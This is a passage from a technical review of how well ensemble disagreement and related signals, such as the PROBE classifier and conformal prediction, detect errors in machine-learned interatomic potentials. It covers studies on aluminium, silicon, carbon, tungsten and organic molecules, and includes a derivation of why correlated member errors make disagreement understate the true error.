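Lowering the threshold would compensate for understated errors if the factor were the same everywhere, but it wouldn't improve how well disagreement ranks predictions by error. Kahle and Zipoli found both problems in aluminium. A disagreement of 10 meV/Å went with errors of about 100 meV/Å, and the ranking was poor. At 1,500 kelvin, a threshold strict enough to catch the large errors also flagged nearly all the accurate predictions. Recall and precision were both high only when the limit on acceptable error was so low that almost every prediction exceeded it. Water and benzene had the same trade-off, even though the benzene committee was well calibrated.

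Disagreement worked better for choosing training data, except on aluminium. There, force components with high disagreement had only marginally larger errors than randomly picked ones, and Kahle and Zipoli concluded that random selection was preferable because it is simpler and takes less computation. On water and benzene, choosing by disagreement raised the chance of finding a large error, although most of the flagged predictions were still accurate.

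These results may explain why different selection methods have all produced good potentials. Kahle and Zipoli point to an earlier project that chose new training data at random from its own simulations and also produced an accurate potential. DP-GEN's success with copper is weaker evidence for selecting data by disagreement than it seems, because any loop that kept adding configurations from the relevant temperatures and pressures might have done well. According to the review by Chepkasov and colleagues, the field still has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or diversity-based baseline.

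### A committee and a trained classifier on 3.76 million molecules

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, ran a much larger test with a less favourable result. They trained a committee of four AIMNet2 models, which are potentials for organic molecules containing up to 14 different elements. Across 3.76 million molecules absent from the training data, the rank correlation between the committee's disagreement about the total energy and the actual error in the energy was 0.229.

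They then labeled a prediction unreliable if its energy was off by at least 1.64 kcal/mol (about 71 meV for the whole molecule), the median error on the training data. About 60% of predictions on the test set were reliable, so calling every prediction reliable would have been right that often. Flagging the half of the molecules with the highest committee disagreement as unreliable, and treating the rest as reliable, was right for 57.6% of the molecules.

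This comparison makes the committee look worse than it was. Someone who always answers "reliable" never catches an error, and accuracy hides this because it gives equal credit for clearing a good prediction and for catching a bad one. The published scores are enough to work out approximate recall and precision:

| Method | Share flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reliable" | 0% | 0% | none | 60% |
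| Flag half at random | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Committee of four | 50% | 60% | 48% | 57.6% |
| PROBE classifier | 37% | 61% | 66% | 71.6% |

The committee was a poor alarm, only slightly better than random flagging. It flagged half of all the molecules and still missed about two in five unreliable predictions.

PROBE, the method in the last row, is a small classifier that Mehdi and colleagues trained to recognise unreliable predictions. They ran AIMNet2 on its own training molecules and compared each predicted energy with the DFT value. They labelled molecules with errors above the median "unreliable" and the rest "reliable". When AIMNet2 predicts an energy, it computes 256 numbers for each atom that describe the atom's surroundings. PROBE learns to predict the label from these numbers, the predicted energy and the number of atoms. Training PROBE doesn't change AIMNet2. Once trained, PROBE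 estimates the probability that a new prediction is unreliable, and needs only one run of one potential plus less than 1% extra computation.

At its default setting, PROBE had about the same recall as the committee but raised a quarter fewer flags. For the 24% of molecules where PROBE gave one answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 93.2% of the time. On MACE-OFF23, a potential with a different architecture, the same classifier design reached 80.5% accuracy over all molecules, though Mehdi and colleagues did not test a committee on that potential.

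Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but PROBE had to be trained on AIMNet2 predictions with known errors before it could recognise unreliable ones. This is often practical for a potential because the labels already exist in its training data, but the developers of a large potential may not release that data. PROBE also performs worse on chemistry that was absent from its training, and it needs many examples of both reliable and unreliable predictions. When Mehdi and colleagues moved the boundary between the two away from the median, so that unreliable predictions became rarer or more common, performance fell substantially because the classifier tended to predict the majority class. For rare, severe errors, they recommend keeping the median boundary and acting only when the predicted probability of unreliability is high.

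The comparison also put the committee at some disadvantage. Mehdi and colleagues divided the committee's disagreement by the square root of the number of atoms to reduce the effect of molecule size, but they did not scale the error. Larger molecules tend to have larger total errors, so the division may have removed information useful for predicting error. PROBE, by contrast, received the number of atoms as an input.

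PROBE also seemed to pick better training data than committee disagreement did. Over two rounds that each added a million molecules, the typical energy error fell by 16% with PROBE and by 7% with committee disagreement. But Mehdi and colleagues ran each method only once and did not test random selection, so the experiment can't show whether either method is better than choosing molecules at random.

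### Committees of published potentials

The most favourable results come from committees whose members different groups built separately. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven published general-purpose potentials. Because the potentials already existed, nobody had to train anything. For each configuration, they calculated

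U = √[ Σ_k w_k (max_j |F_j,k − F̄_j|)² ]

Here F_j,k is the force that potential k predicts for atom j, and F̄_j is the average over the potentials. The weight w_k is larger for potentials with smaller force errors, and the weights sum to 1. U is therefore large if several accurate potentials each differ greatly from the average on at least one atom.

On a test set of more than a million configurations, the rank correlation between U and the force error was 0.87. With equal weights, the best committee had six members and reached 0.82, and adding less accurate potentials lowered the correlation. Liu and colleagues chose the number of members using this same test set, so 0.87 may be slightly optimistic. However, the committee did about as well on datasets that other researchers had collected for single materials. Metals and alloys had the highest correlation, at 0.92, followed by inorganic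 compounds at 0.88. A mixed group that included carbon, battery materials and porous crystals had a correlation of 0.82.

U was also close in size to the actual error without recalibration, and it was high for the worst predictions. On an alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, the overall force error was 10 eV/Å because the predictions for a few configurations were badly wrong. Discarding the 5% with the highest disagreement brought the overall error below 0.1 eV/Å. For carbon, however, disagreement was much less useful for separating good predictions from bad ones.

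Liu and colleagues then used the committee to train a small, fast potential for tungsten. The most accurate published potential supplied the labels where disagreement was low, and DFT supplied them where it was high. This scheme depends on recall, because an error made with low disagreement enters the training data as if it were correct. Even so, the new potential was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT labels, and it needed only 4% as many of them.

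A comparison in the same paper shows that a rank correlation can be a poor guide to the worst cases. Orb, another published potential, has a built-in confidence score whose rank correlation with error was also 0.87, but some configurations with moderate scores had errors above 10 eV/Å. Using the committee's disagreement, Liu and colleagues could accept about 80% of configurations and keep the typical force error below 0.06 eV/Å, compared with only about 40% using Orb's score. Part of this gap may come from the predictions themselves, since the comparison used the error of the committee's average prediction for the committee and the error of Orb's own prediction for Orb. Tan and colleagues had warned that a signal can order most predictions correctly and still give low uncertainty to predictions with large errors.

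In an earlier study from the same research group, *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a less varied committee on metals and alloys with defects. All six models came from a single family, EquiformerV2. Disagreement again tracked error, but it underestimated the size of the force errors.

### Forces, energies and networks with several heads

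Building a committee does not require training several whole networks. In *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) attached eight output modules, called heads, to one shared network that describes each atom's surroundings. Each head turns that description into its own energy prediction. The team trained each head on a different part of the data to make the heads differ.

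Beck and colleagues compared such a committee, whose members share almost everything, with eight fully separate networks on a drug-like molecule, training at 300 kelvin and testing at 1,200. The disagreement in forces was nearly as informative with shared networks as with separate ones. After they rescaled the disagreement, neither committee had large force errors with low disagreement, which is desirable in a trigger for oversight.

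On a set of ten small organic molecules, disagreement tracked energy errors much less closely than force errors. The Pearson correlation between disagreement and energy error was 0.37 both for the separate networks and for heads trained on non-overlapping data, but 0.29 when the heads' training data overlapped. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line rather than how well two rankings match.

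Beck and colleagues then added eight heads to MACE-MP-0b, a general-purpose potential, and left the rest unchanged. Training the heads took 37 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 2,600 for the original potential. Disagreement still tracked force errors well on average, but the heads now occasionally agreed on a wrong force. They suspect this happens when a test configuration resembles the training data closely enough for all the heads to respond alike. Similarly, when they had left one of the organic molecules out of the training data, disagreement was still very low for some of its atoms, apparently because other molecules contained atoms with similar neighbours.

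Before calculating the correlations for the general-purpose test, Beck and colleagues removed 764 force components on which the original potential was off by more than 5 eV/Å, and 18 energies on which it was off by more than 1 eV. This was statistically sound, because these points, 0.019% of the data, would have dominated the result. But a researcher who uses disagreement as an alarm cares most about these large errors, and the published correlations don't show how many of them the committee would have flagged.

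Using the committee to choose training data for the heads cut the set from 146,000 structures to 8,000. On new materials, the resulting potential was only modestly more accurate than one trained on 8,000 randomly chosen structures.

### Committees and single-model signals

Before Mehdi and colleagues, Tan and colleagues compared committees with three signals that each come from a single model. In mean-variance estimation, the network predicts an error range along with each force. Evidential regression also estimates how much evidence the network has for its prediction. A Gaussian mixture model represents the training data as overlapping clouds in the network's internal representation and gives a high score to any configuration outside them.

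The three datasets differed in how far the test data went beyond the training data. For small organic molecules, both came from the same simulations. For ammonia, the training set had 78 configurations near the molecule's resting shape, and the 200 test configurations reached much higher energies. The silica glass dataset included fractures, and its test configurations were chosen to be difficult.

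No method was best in every case. Mean-variance estimation worked well only when the test data resembled the training data, and the Gaussian mixture did better when it didn't. Evidential regression was never the best choice. Committees performed best on unfamiliar configurations, and active learning with them produced the most stable simulations. PROBE's result doesn't directly contradict these findings, because Tan and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on labelled errors.

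Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, found a similar split with a wider range of methods. Networks that predict their own error range were competitive with committees where training data was dense. Where it was sparse, those networks tended to overestimate the error, while committees tended to underestimate it. For an alarm, underestimating is the more serious mistake, because it lets an error through, and large errors are most likely where data is sparse. Overestimating leads to an unnecessary DFT calculation.

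### Uniform and mixed training data

The same kind of committee can also do well or badly depending on its training data. Shuang and colleagues studied tungsten using atomic cluster expansion potentials, whose size they could vary from 15 to 945 terms. They flagged a configuration if its disagreement exceeded the third quartile of the training errors plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, a threshold higher than nearly all the training errors.

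In the more uniform case, the potentials were trained on deformed crystals, simple defects and simulation snapshots, then tested on more complex defects. Disagreement in forces among a committee of six large potentials missed about 16% of the high-error configurations, and disagreement in energies missed about 33%. The extrapolation grade, which uses a single potential to measure whether a configuration lies outside the range of the training data, flagged more than 99% of the test configurations.

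The 15-term potentials had large errors on the test data but flagged very little of it, because their errors on the training data were also large and raised the threshold. Larger, more accurate potentials flagged far more, and their disagreement ranked the test errors better. Kahle and Zipoli had suspected instead that more accurate networks are more overconfident. Both can be true, since a committee may rank its errors correctly while underestimating all of them.

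In the mixed case from the previous section, disagreement tracked the force error well, but the committee flagged only 0.076% of the test configurations. Shuang and colleagues counted every unflagged configuration as a failure. This somewhat overstates the harm, because the test errors formed two groups, one near 0.0001 eV/Å and the other near 0.1 eV/Å, and missing configurations with errors near 0.0001 eV/Å would do no damage. But the committee also missed configurations in the group with larger errors.

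The extrapolation grade flagged 75.4% of the same configurations, although it correlated less closely with the size of the error. Choosing between the two signals by correlation would therefore have meant choosing the one that flagged almost no configurations.

### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things, and their numbers can't go on a single scale.

| Study | Committee | What was compared | Result |
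|---|---|---|---|
| Kahle and Zipoli | 8 networks, same architecture and data | single force components | factor of 1.4 to 14 needed to cover 90% of errors |
| Mehdi and colleagues | 4 networks, same architecture and data | total energy of one molecule | rank correlation 0.23 |
| Beck and colleagues, ten molecules | 8 networks or 8 heads | total energy of one molecule | Pearson correlation 0.29 to 0.37 |
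| Shuang and colleagues, uniform data | 6 potentials of the same type | forces across one configuration | about 16% of high-error cases missed |
| Liu and colleagues | 11 published potentials | forces across one configuration | rank correlation 0.87 |

The results conflict partly because some are for energies and others for forces. The two lowest correlations in the table are both for energies, and in the tungsten study disagreement in energies was also a weaker signal of error than disagreement in forces. A likely reason is that errors around different atoms can cancel in the total energy. The committee's prediction may then be right by luck where its members disagree, or wrong where they happen to agree. The result for AIMNet2 is therefore weak evidence of how well a committee would have found force errors in the same molecules, which Mehdi and colleagues did not test.

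How closely disagreement tracks error also depends on the size of what is being ranked. Shuang and colleagues used the same committee and data to rank whole configurations and single atoms, and the correlation was consistently higher for configurations. For single atoms, the committee missed some errors as large as 1 eV/Å and flagged others as small as 0.05 eV/Å. Kahle and Zipoli's test on single force components was harder still, and may have been harder than necessary for a researcher who only needs to know whether to run DFT on a configuration.

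The range of difficulty probably has the largest effect on the correlations. Suppose disagreement is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors themselves typically vary by a factor of ten around their middle value, the rank correlation will be about 0.89. If they vary by a factor of only 1.6, the same signal will have a correlation of about 0.37, because a factor of three is now enough to scramble the order. (Both figures assume that the logarithms of the errors and of the mismatch follow bell curves.)

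Liu and colleagues' first test covered about five orders of magnitude in disagreement, and their later datasets covered even more. The tests ranked single configurations pooled from many materials, so a committee could get a high correlation largely by disagreeing more on the harder kinds of material. The range was narrower with AIMNet2. The 100,000 molecules that PROBE rated safest had an average error of 0.49 kcal/mol, and the 100,000 it rated most doubtful averaged 11.3, a factor of 23. The two signals could therefore be closer in quality than 0.87 and 0.23 suggest. A user choosing which of ten thousand fairly similar configurations of one material to check should expect something closer to the lower figure.

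The remaining difference is the make-up of the committee, and the evidence on whether it matters is mixed. Liu and colleagues' eleven potentials differed in architecture, size and training data, while Kahle and Zipoli's networks differed only in their random seeds. Kahle and Zipoli got a better warning signal in a simple two-atom test when they varied the networks' internal functions. But Beck and colleagues lost little by making eight heads share one network. None of these studies tested a varied committee and a uniform one on the same large test set, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.23 comes from the committee's variety.

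*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) provides more direct evidence that similar ensemble members make similar mistakes. The errors of 30 networks trained on liquid silicon from different random starting points had a correlation of 0.85 with one another, and giving the networks different training data did not lower the correlation.

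## Why a committee can agree on a wrong answer

When the errors of 30 silicon networks have a correlation of 0.85, most of the networks predict too high or too low on the same configurations. Disagreement doesn't measure this shared error, because subtracting one prediction from another cancels it.

### The part of the error that cancels

Suppose a committee has M members, and write the prediction of member s as the true value plus an error, y_s = t + e_s. Let every member have the same mean squared error v, averaged over many configurations, and let the product of any two members' errors average rv:

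⟨e_s²⟩ = v, and ⟨e_s e_u⟩ = rv for two different members s and u

Here r is the correlation between the members' errors. It is 1 if all members make identical errors and 0 if their errors are unrelated and average to zero.

The committee's prediction is the mean of its members' predictions, so its error is the mean error ē. Squaring ē gives M² products. M of them average v, and the other M(M − 1) average rv:

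⟨ē²⟩ = [Mv + M(M − 1)rv] / M² = v[r + (1 − r)/M]

The true value drops out of the disagreement, because a member's distance from the committee's mean is e_s − ē. The squares of these distances add up to Σe_s² − Mē², so

⟨σ²⟩ = [Mv − Mv(r + (1 − r)/M)] / (M − 1) = v(1 − r)

Dividing the first result by the second and taking the square root gives the ratio of typical error to typical disagreement:

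√[r/(1 − r) + 1/M]

| Correlation r | 4 members | 30 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.43 | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| 0.99 | 9.96 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

When the members' errors are independent, their disagreement overstates the committee's error. When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, disagreement and error are about equal. Above 0.5, disagreement understates the error, and adding members barely changes the ratio between them.

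This illustration assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it is not a forecast for any real committee. It also describes averages, and the ratio for a single configuration can be far worse. The formula's r is an uncentred correlation, while the silicon figure of 0.85 is a Pearson correlation, which subtracts each network's average error first. The two can differ greatly. For example, if every member is 1 eV too low on every configuration, with an independent scatter of 0.1 eV, the Pearson correlation is zero but r is 0.99, and the error is ten times the disagreement.

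Kahle and Zipoli also found a factor of roughly ten for aluminium and water. Shared errors with an r near 0.99 would account for their result, though they did not measure r. Mehdi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.23, which is harder to interpret. They consider it consistent with members making the same mistakes on unfamiliar chemistry, but a narrow range of difficulty would also lower the correlation, even if the members' errors were independent.

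### Thirty networks trained on liquid silicon

In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Shuaihua Lu and colleagues trained the silicon networks on simulations of the liquid at 2,000 kelvin and five densities. Atoms in a liquid pass through many different arrangements, so one could reasonably hope that the data would also cover much of what happens in a solid. The researchers tested the committee on eight crystal structures, and also on a crystal with a missing atom (a vacancy), a crystal with an extra atom (an interstitial) and a surface.

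On new liquid configurations, the predicted forces were off by 63 meV/Å on average, and the committee's disagreement about energies roughly matched its error. On the crystals, the error was up to about five times the disagreement, which corresponds to an r of about 0.96 by the formula above. The committee also wrongly predicted that the most stable crystal was hexagonal diamond rather than the ordinary cubic kind. When the researchers varied the volume of the cubic crystal, the disagreement changed a lot while the error stayed large and nearly constant, so multiplying the disagreement by a fixed factor would not have made it match the error.

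The committee did worse on defects. Its predictions of formation energy, the energy needed to create a defect, were off by around 1 eV for both the vacancy and the interstitial. Its prediction of the surface energy was 0.5 eV too low. In all three cases the DFT value was more than one standard deviation from the committee's prediction. As the atoms around the vacancy settled into place, the disagreement changed by more than a factor of two, but the error stayed near 1 eV.

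However, the committee's disagreement gave warning of these failures, because it was far higher for the defects than for the liquid. An alarm set at the highest disagreement on the liquid test data, about 2 meV per atom, would have flagged every kind of solid in the study, including solids that the committee described well. Two crystals with closely packed atoms, fcc and hcp, both had a disagreement of around 2 meV per atom, so no threshold on disagreement could have separated them. Yet the committee's energies were accurate for fcc and much less accurate for hcp, and it predicted that hcp is less stable than fcc, when DFT gives the opposite order.

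To vary the training data, Lu and colleagues drew eight sets of 5,000 configurations from a pool of 25,000 and trained a committee on each. The errors were as strongly correlated as before, at 0.88, even though two sets drawn independently from such a pool share only about a fifth of their configurations. The sets were still similar because they all came from the same five simulations, in which successive snapshots are nearly identical, and none of the sets contained a crystal.

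In silicon, disagreement was 2 to 2.5 times larger with 30 networks than with 4, although the formula predicts that average squared disagreement does not depend on the number of members. This could happen if a few unusual networks account for much of the spread, since a committee of four will often contain none of them. If so, the small committees that most researchers use would be more overconfident than they appear in the table.

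### Disagreement that falls as the error grows

In the silicon study, disagreement was at least larger on solids than on the liquid, but Kurniawan and colleagues found that it does not always keep rising as configurations become less familiar. They built four committees of 100 models each, one for each method: bootstrap, dropout, random starting parameters, and snapshots from a single training run. They trained the models on diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. On held-out data of the same kind, the four committees had energy errors of 6 to 9 meV per atom, about the same as on their training data.

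The harder test was to stretch and compress each crystal in small steps and compare the predicted energies with DFT. The energy should rise in both directions from the crystal's resting size. For graphene and graphite, the committees were accurate near that size. For diamond, most of the DFT values lay outside the one-standard-deviation band, and the predicted energy levelled off under stretching instead of rising. Although the training data included 759 diamond configurations, their atomic surroundings hardly overlapped with those in the test.

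As the crystals moved beyond the training data, disagreement rose at first, though more slowly than the error. Farther from the training data, disagreement levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of committee and all three materials, although graphene and graphite had to be strained by up to 20% before it appeared. An alarm based on disagreement could therefore flag a moderately compressed crystal but fail to flag the same crystal under stronger compression, where the prediction is worse.

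One possible explanation involves the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. These networks used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out at −1 and +1. Far from the training data, many units may be saturated, meaning they are on the flat parts of the function, so further changes to the configuration would hardly affect any member's output. In graphene with a lattice spacing of 2.0 Å, far outside the training data, the outputs of the final activation function clustered at −1 and +1, and disagreement was low. At 2.3 Å, the outputs were more spread out and disagreement was higher.

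But the outputs also clustered at their extremes when graphene was near its resting size, which is well inside the training data. Saturation therefore occurs in familiar configurations too, and Kurniawan and colleagues concluded that it does not fully explain the fall in disagreement. It may still contribute. They did not try another activation function, which would have been a more direct test.

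The researchers tried to force more variety by having dropout switch off more than the original 10% of units. The band for stretched diamond widened, as it should have, but for compressed diamond neither the disagreement nor the error changed much. At 80%, the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

### Eight networks and two atoms

Kahle and Zipoli did compare activation functions, in a test small enough to plot every member's prediction against the truth. The system is a pair of atoms, the only input is the distance d between them, and a formula known as the Lennard-Jones potential supplies the true energy:

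E(d) = 4D[(a/d)¹² − (a/d)⁶]

For argon, Kahle and Zipoli set D to 10.34 meV and a to 0.34 nanometres. The energy is lowest at about 0.38 nanometres and rises towards zero as the atoms move apart. They trained eight networks, differing only in their random starting parameters, on ten points between roughly 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres.

The networks were accurate within that range, but outside it, networks with similar units erred in the same direction. Beyond 0.45 nanometres, networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, predicted energies that were too low. Networks with ReLU or CELU units, whose outputs keep rising in a straight line, predicted energies that were too high. Kahle and Zipoli suspect that these networks extend the slope of the curve at the nearest training points. A straight line extended from the curve at 0.45 nanometres reaches +6.6 meV at 0.65 nanometres, where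 the formula gives a true energy of −0.8 meV. Eight networks that all extended this line would agree closely on an energy with the wrong sign.

This makes it doubtful that a different activation function would have solved the problem in carbon. Replacing tanh with ReLU might keep the outputs from flattening, but the members would probably share a different error. Mixing activation functions within each network increased disagreement at long distances, where it was needed, but at short distances the mixed networks still shared a bias towards slopes that were too gentle.

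### When no setting of the parameters is right

The two-atom networks were flexible enough to fit the whole curve, so a few more training points at long distances would have corrected them. A misspecified potential lacks that flexibility, so more data would not fully correct it.

More data can make a misspecified committee agree more closely without making it more accurate. Suppose each member fits a straight line to its own random sample of points on the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, which has a typical error of 0.075. With 100 points each, the members' disagreement is about 0.012. With 10,000 points each, it falls to about 0.0012, but the error is still 0.075. The ratio of error to disagreement therefore rises from 6 to about 60, and r rises from 0.975 to 0.9997. If all the members train on the same points, their disagreement is exactly zero, because only one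 line fits those points best, whatever the starting parameters.

Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, explain why more formal methods fail in the same way. Bayesian inference, the standard way to express doubt about parameters, gives each setting Θ a weight

π(Θ) ∝ π₀(Θ) exp[−N L(Θ)]

where π₀ is the weight before seeing any data, N is the number of training values and L is the average loss, a measure of how badly the setting fits. As N grows, nearly all the weight collects at the setting with the lowest loss, even if that setting fits poorly. The width of the distribution reflects doubt about which setting is best, and contains no information about how wrong the best one is. When Swinburne and Perez fitted a quadratic to 100 points on a sine wave, even a band of three standard deviations was too narrow to cover the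 errors.

Neural networks can differ from one another more than straight lines can, because training can end at many different parameter settings with a similar loss. Perez and colleagues point out that committees usually need this variety of solutions to disagree appreciably, and that there is no theoretical guarantee that their disagreement will bound the error.

Their alternative is a committee whose members are built to disagree wherever the model cannot fit the data. For each training value, they find the parameters that reproduce that value exactly and fit everything else as well as possible. A misspecified model has no single parameter setting that reproduces all the values, so these fits differ however much data there is. They then enclose the fits in a box in parameter space and draw committee members at random from inside it. For linear potentials, this takes only about twice as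 long as an ordinary Bayesian fit.

Perez and colleagues tested the method on their linear tungsten potential. The best-fitting potential was off by 0.6 to 1.0 eV on the formation energies of five kinds of interstitial, and it ranked their stability in the wrong order. It also overestimated the energy barrier for an atom to hop into a neighbouring vacancy by about 0.5 eV. Hopping rates depend exponentially on the barrier, so at 1,000 kelvin this error would make hops roughly 330 times too rare.

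For the interstitials, the standard deviation among 500 potentials drawn from the box was 0.75 to 0.85 eV, close to the actual errors, and the range of predictions always included the DFT value. For surfaces, the disagreement was about four times too large, which is safer in an alarm than being too small. On ordinary test data, the range did not include the DFT value for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of force components. Disagreement can therefore reveal misspecification if the members are chosen for that purpose. Perez and colleagues did not test an ordinary committee on the same defects, so the study does not show how much worse one would have done.

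Mehdi and colleagues mistakenly cite this work as showing that ensemble disagreement missed the errors of MACE-MPA-0, a large general-purpose potential, on tungsten defects. All the defect results come from the small linear potential. The test of MACE-MPA-0 used energies from the Materials Project, a database of compounds from across the periodic table, and applied the method to a linear correction added to the potential's predictions. About 1% of the test energies fell outside the range of corrected predictions.

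Large networks can also be misspecified, for example by their cutoff distance. Two ions with charges of +1 and −1, six ångströms apart in a vacuum, attract each other with a force of about 400 meV/Å. A potential with a five-ångström cutoff and no separate term for electric charge treats each ion as if it were alone and predicts no force. All members of a committee built this way make the same prediction, whatever their training data, starting parameters or activation functions, so their disagreement is exactly zero.

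### Errors that every member inherits

A committee can also reproduce its labels perfectly and still be wrong, because the labels contain errors. Kuryla and colleagues, who recomputed the forces in four public datasets, first checked whether the forces on the atoms of each isolated molecule added up to zero, as they must. In the part of the ANI-1x dataset that was meant to be more accurate, only 0.1% of configurations had a leftover force below 1 meV/Å per atom. The share was 43% for AIMNet2, 61% for Transition1x and 99% for SPICE. In the first three datasets, the leftover forces came from an approximation that older versions of the DFT program ORCA use to speed up part of the calculation.

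Force labels can add up to zero even when they are wrong, because errors on different atoms can cancel. Many configurations with a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom still had errors above 1 meV/Å in the individual forces.

How much a committee inherits the errors in its training labels depends on their pattern. Random errors tend to average out over many training examples. A potential that calculates forces from the slope of an energy also cannot reproduce a nonzero net force, because its forces always add up to zero. Errors tied to particular kinds of molecule are more dangerous. SPICE was the most accurate of the four datasets, but it contains a small number of very large errors, often in molecules with bromine or iodine. A network could learn these errors as if they were properties of those elements, and so could every other network trained on the same labels.

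Ordinary testing might not expose the problem. If the test labels come from the same calculations, a potential that has learned the errors scores better than one that predicts the correct forces. Kuryla and colleagues worry more about errors in the test labels than in the training labels, because a potential may tolerate some noise in training, but noisy test labels always distort the measured accuracy.

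Tighter numerical settings remove these errors but not those caused by the approximation in DFT itself. A committee that perfectly reproduced DFT calculations of copper would agree on DFT's stacking-fault energy, which is about 13% below the measured value. Chepkasov and colleagues note that active learning with more DFT labels cannot correct such discrepancies, and that researchers can instead add measured quantities, such as elastic constants and lattice spacings, to the training data.

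### What more data, more members or more variety can cure

| Why the members agree | More data | More members | More varied members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data has a gap | yes, if it fills the gap | no | sometimes |
| They extrapolate in the same way | yes, as far as the new data reaches | no | partly |
| The model is misspecified | no | no | only if they differ in the feature at fault |
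| The DFT labels contain numerical errors | only with better-converged labels | no | only if their labels differ |
| DFT itself is inaccurate | only from a better method or experiment | no | only if their reference methods differ |

Adding members is the least useful of the three. When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.85, going from 4 members to 30 lowers the committee's typical error by about 2%, and an unlimited number would lower it only slightly more. A larger committee gives a steadier estimate of disagreement but doesn't reduce the error its members share.

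More data works well against gaps if it covers what is missing. Lu and colleagues found that disagreement indicated error no better with 5,000 liquid configurations than with 500, because the missing configurations were solids. Where the members agree on a wrong answer, active learning leaves the gap open until a researcher who knows it matters adds the missing data by hand or a random check happens to find it.

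The evidence on variety is mixed because researchers have varied different things. Resampling the liquid data left the silicon networks' errors as correlated as before. However, Beck and colleagues found that heads trained on overlapping data combined large energy errors with low disagreement more often than heads trained on separate parts of the data. In the two-atom test, mixed activation functions helped on only one side of the training data.

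Variety among the members is most likely to help when they differ in whatever causes their shared error. A member with a longer cutoff could predict some force between the two ions, and the committee would then disagree about them. Adding members that differ only in random seed would never have that effect. To reveal errors in DFT itself, the members would have to learn from different reference methods. But those methods give somewhat different energies even for ordinary configurations, so the members would disagree about predictions that are good enough to use, and more of the flags would be false alarms.

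## Methods for catching errors the committee misses

Disagreement usually understates error, so the simplest remedy is to multiply it by a factor worked out from predictions whose errors are already known.

### Rescaling the disagreement

*AiiDA-TrainsPot* (Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the factor relating disagreement to error in every round of active learning, because it shifts as the potentials improve. After training a committee, the software runs it on the structures that already have DFT labels and fits a straight line between disagreement and error. The user sets the largest acceptable error, by default 100 meV/Å for forces, and the software uses the line to convert it into a threshold on disagreement. For example, if errors are typically 2.5 times the disagreement, the default threshold for forces is 40 meV/Å.

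The team tested this on many forms of carbon, including diamond, graphite, nanotubes and amorphous carbon. Over ten rounds, the labelled set grew from 1,177 to 9,537 structures. In the last round, the relationship between disagreement and error was nearly linear, with a slope far from 1. With the fitted threshold, recall and precision were both close to 1 for force errors up to several hundred meV/Å.

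Kahle and Zipoli found nothing like this, and part of the difference may lie in how Bidoggia and colleagues measured success. The potentials train on about 80% of the labelled structures, so most of the fit concerns familiar configurations. The paper also defines the error ε as the typical distance of the individual members from DFT, which includes the disagreement D by construction:

ε² = D² + (ȳ − t)²

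Here ȳ is the committee's mean and t is the DFT value. If the mean is off by 40 and the disagreement rises from 0 to 30, ε rises from 40 to 50, although the committee's prediction is no worse. (The paper also reports that disagreement overestimated the force errors. This is impossible under its definition, so the plotted error may be a different quantity.)

Multiplying ensemble disagreement by a constant can't make it track the error when disagreement falls as the error grows, as Kurniawan and colleagues saw in strongly strained carbon. Suppose a moderately compressed crystal has a disagreement of 40 and an error of 80, while a strongly compressed one has a disagreement of 20 and an error of 300. A factor of 2 is right for the first crystal but predicts an error of only 40 for the second, which needs a factor of 15. Any disagreement threshold low enough to flag the second crystal also flags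 the first, whose prediction is better. A negative slope would rank the two errors correctly, but it would reverse the ranking near the training data, where disagreement and error rise together.

Good calibration on average can hide such failures. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, illustrate this with a toy model whose average estimated error matches its average actual error, even though the estimates are too low for some predictions and too high for others. One check is to group predictions by estimated uncertainty and test each group's calibration, but this only helps if the labelled data include the troublesome cases.

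### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also multiplies an uncertainty signal by one factor, but it chooses the factor so that the resulting intervals contain the truth at a rate set in advance. The user sets aside n labelled configurations that the potential has not trained on. For each one, the method divides the error by the uncertainty signal u, which can be a committee's disagreement or anything else that tends to rise with error:

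s_i = |y_i − ŷ_i| / u_i

It then sorts these ratios and takes the k-th smallest as the factor q, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. The interval for a new prediction is ŷ ± qu. With 99 calibration configurations and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest ratio, and the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 calibration configurations and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99, because with fewer, k would be larger than n.

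*Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) applies this method to the force on each atom as well as to total energies. Because q is calculated from actual errors, it also corrects for misspecification and for errors the committee members share, if these affect the calibration set and the new configurations in the same way. The guarantee assumes that the new configurations come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

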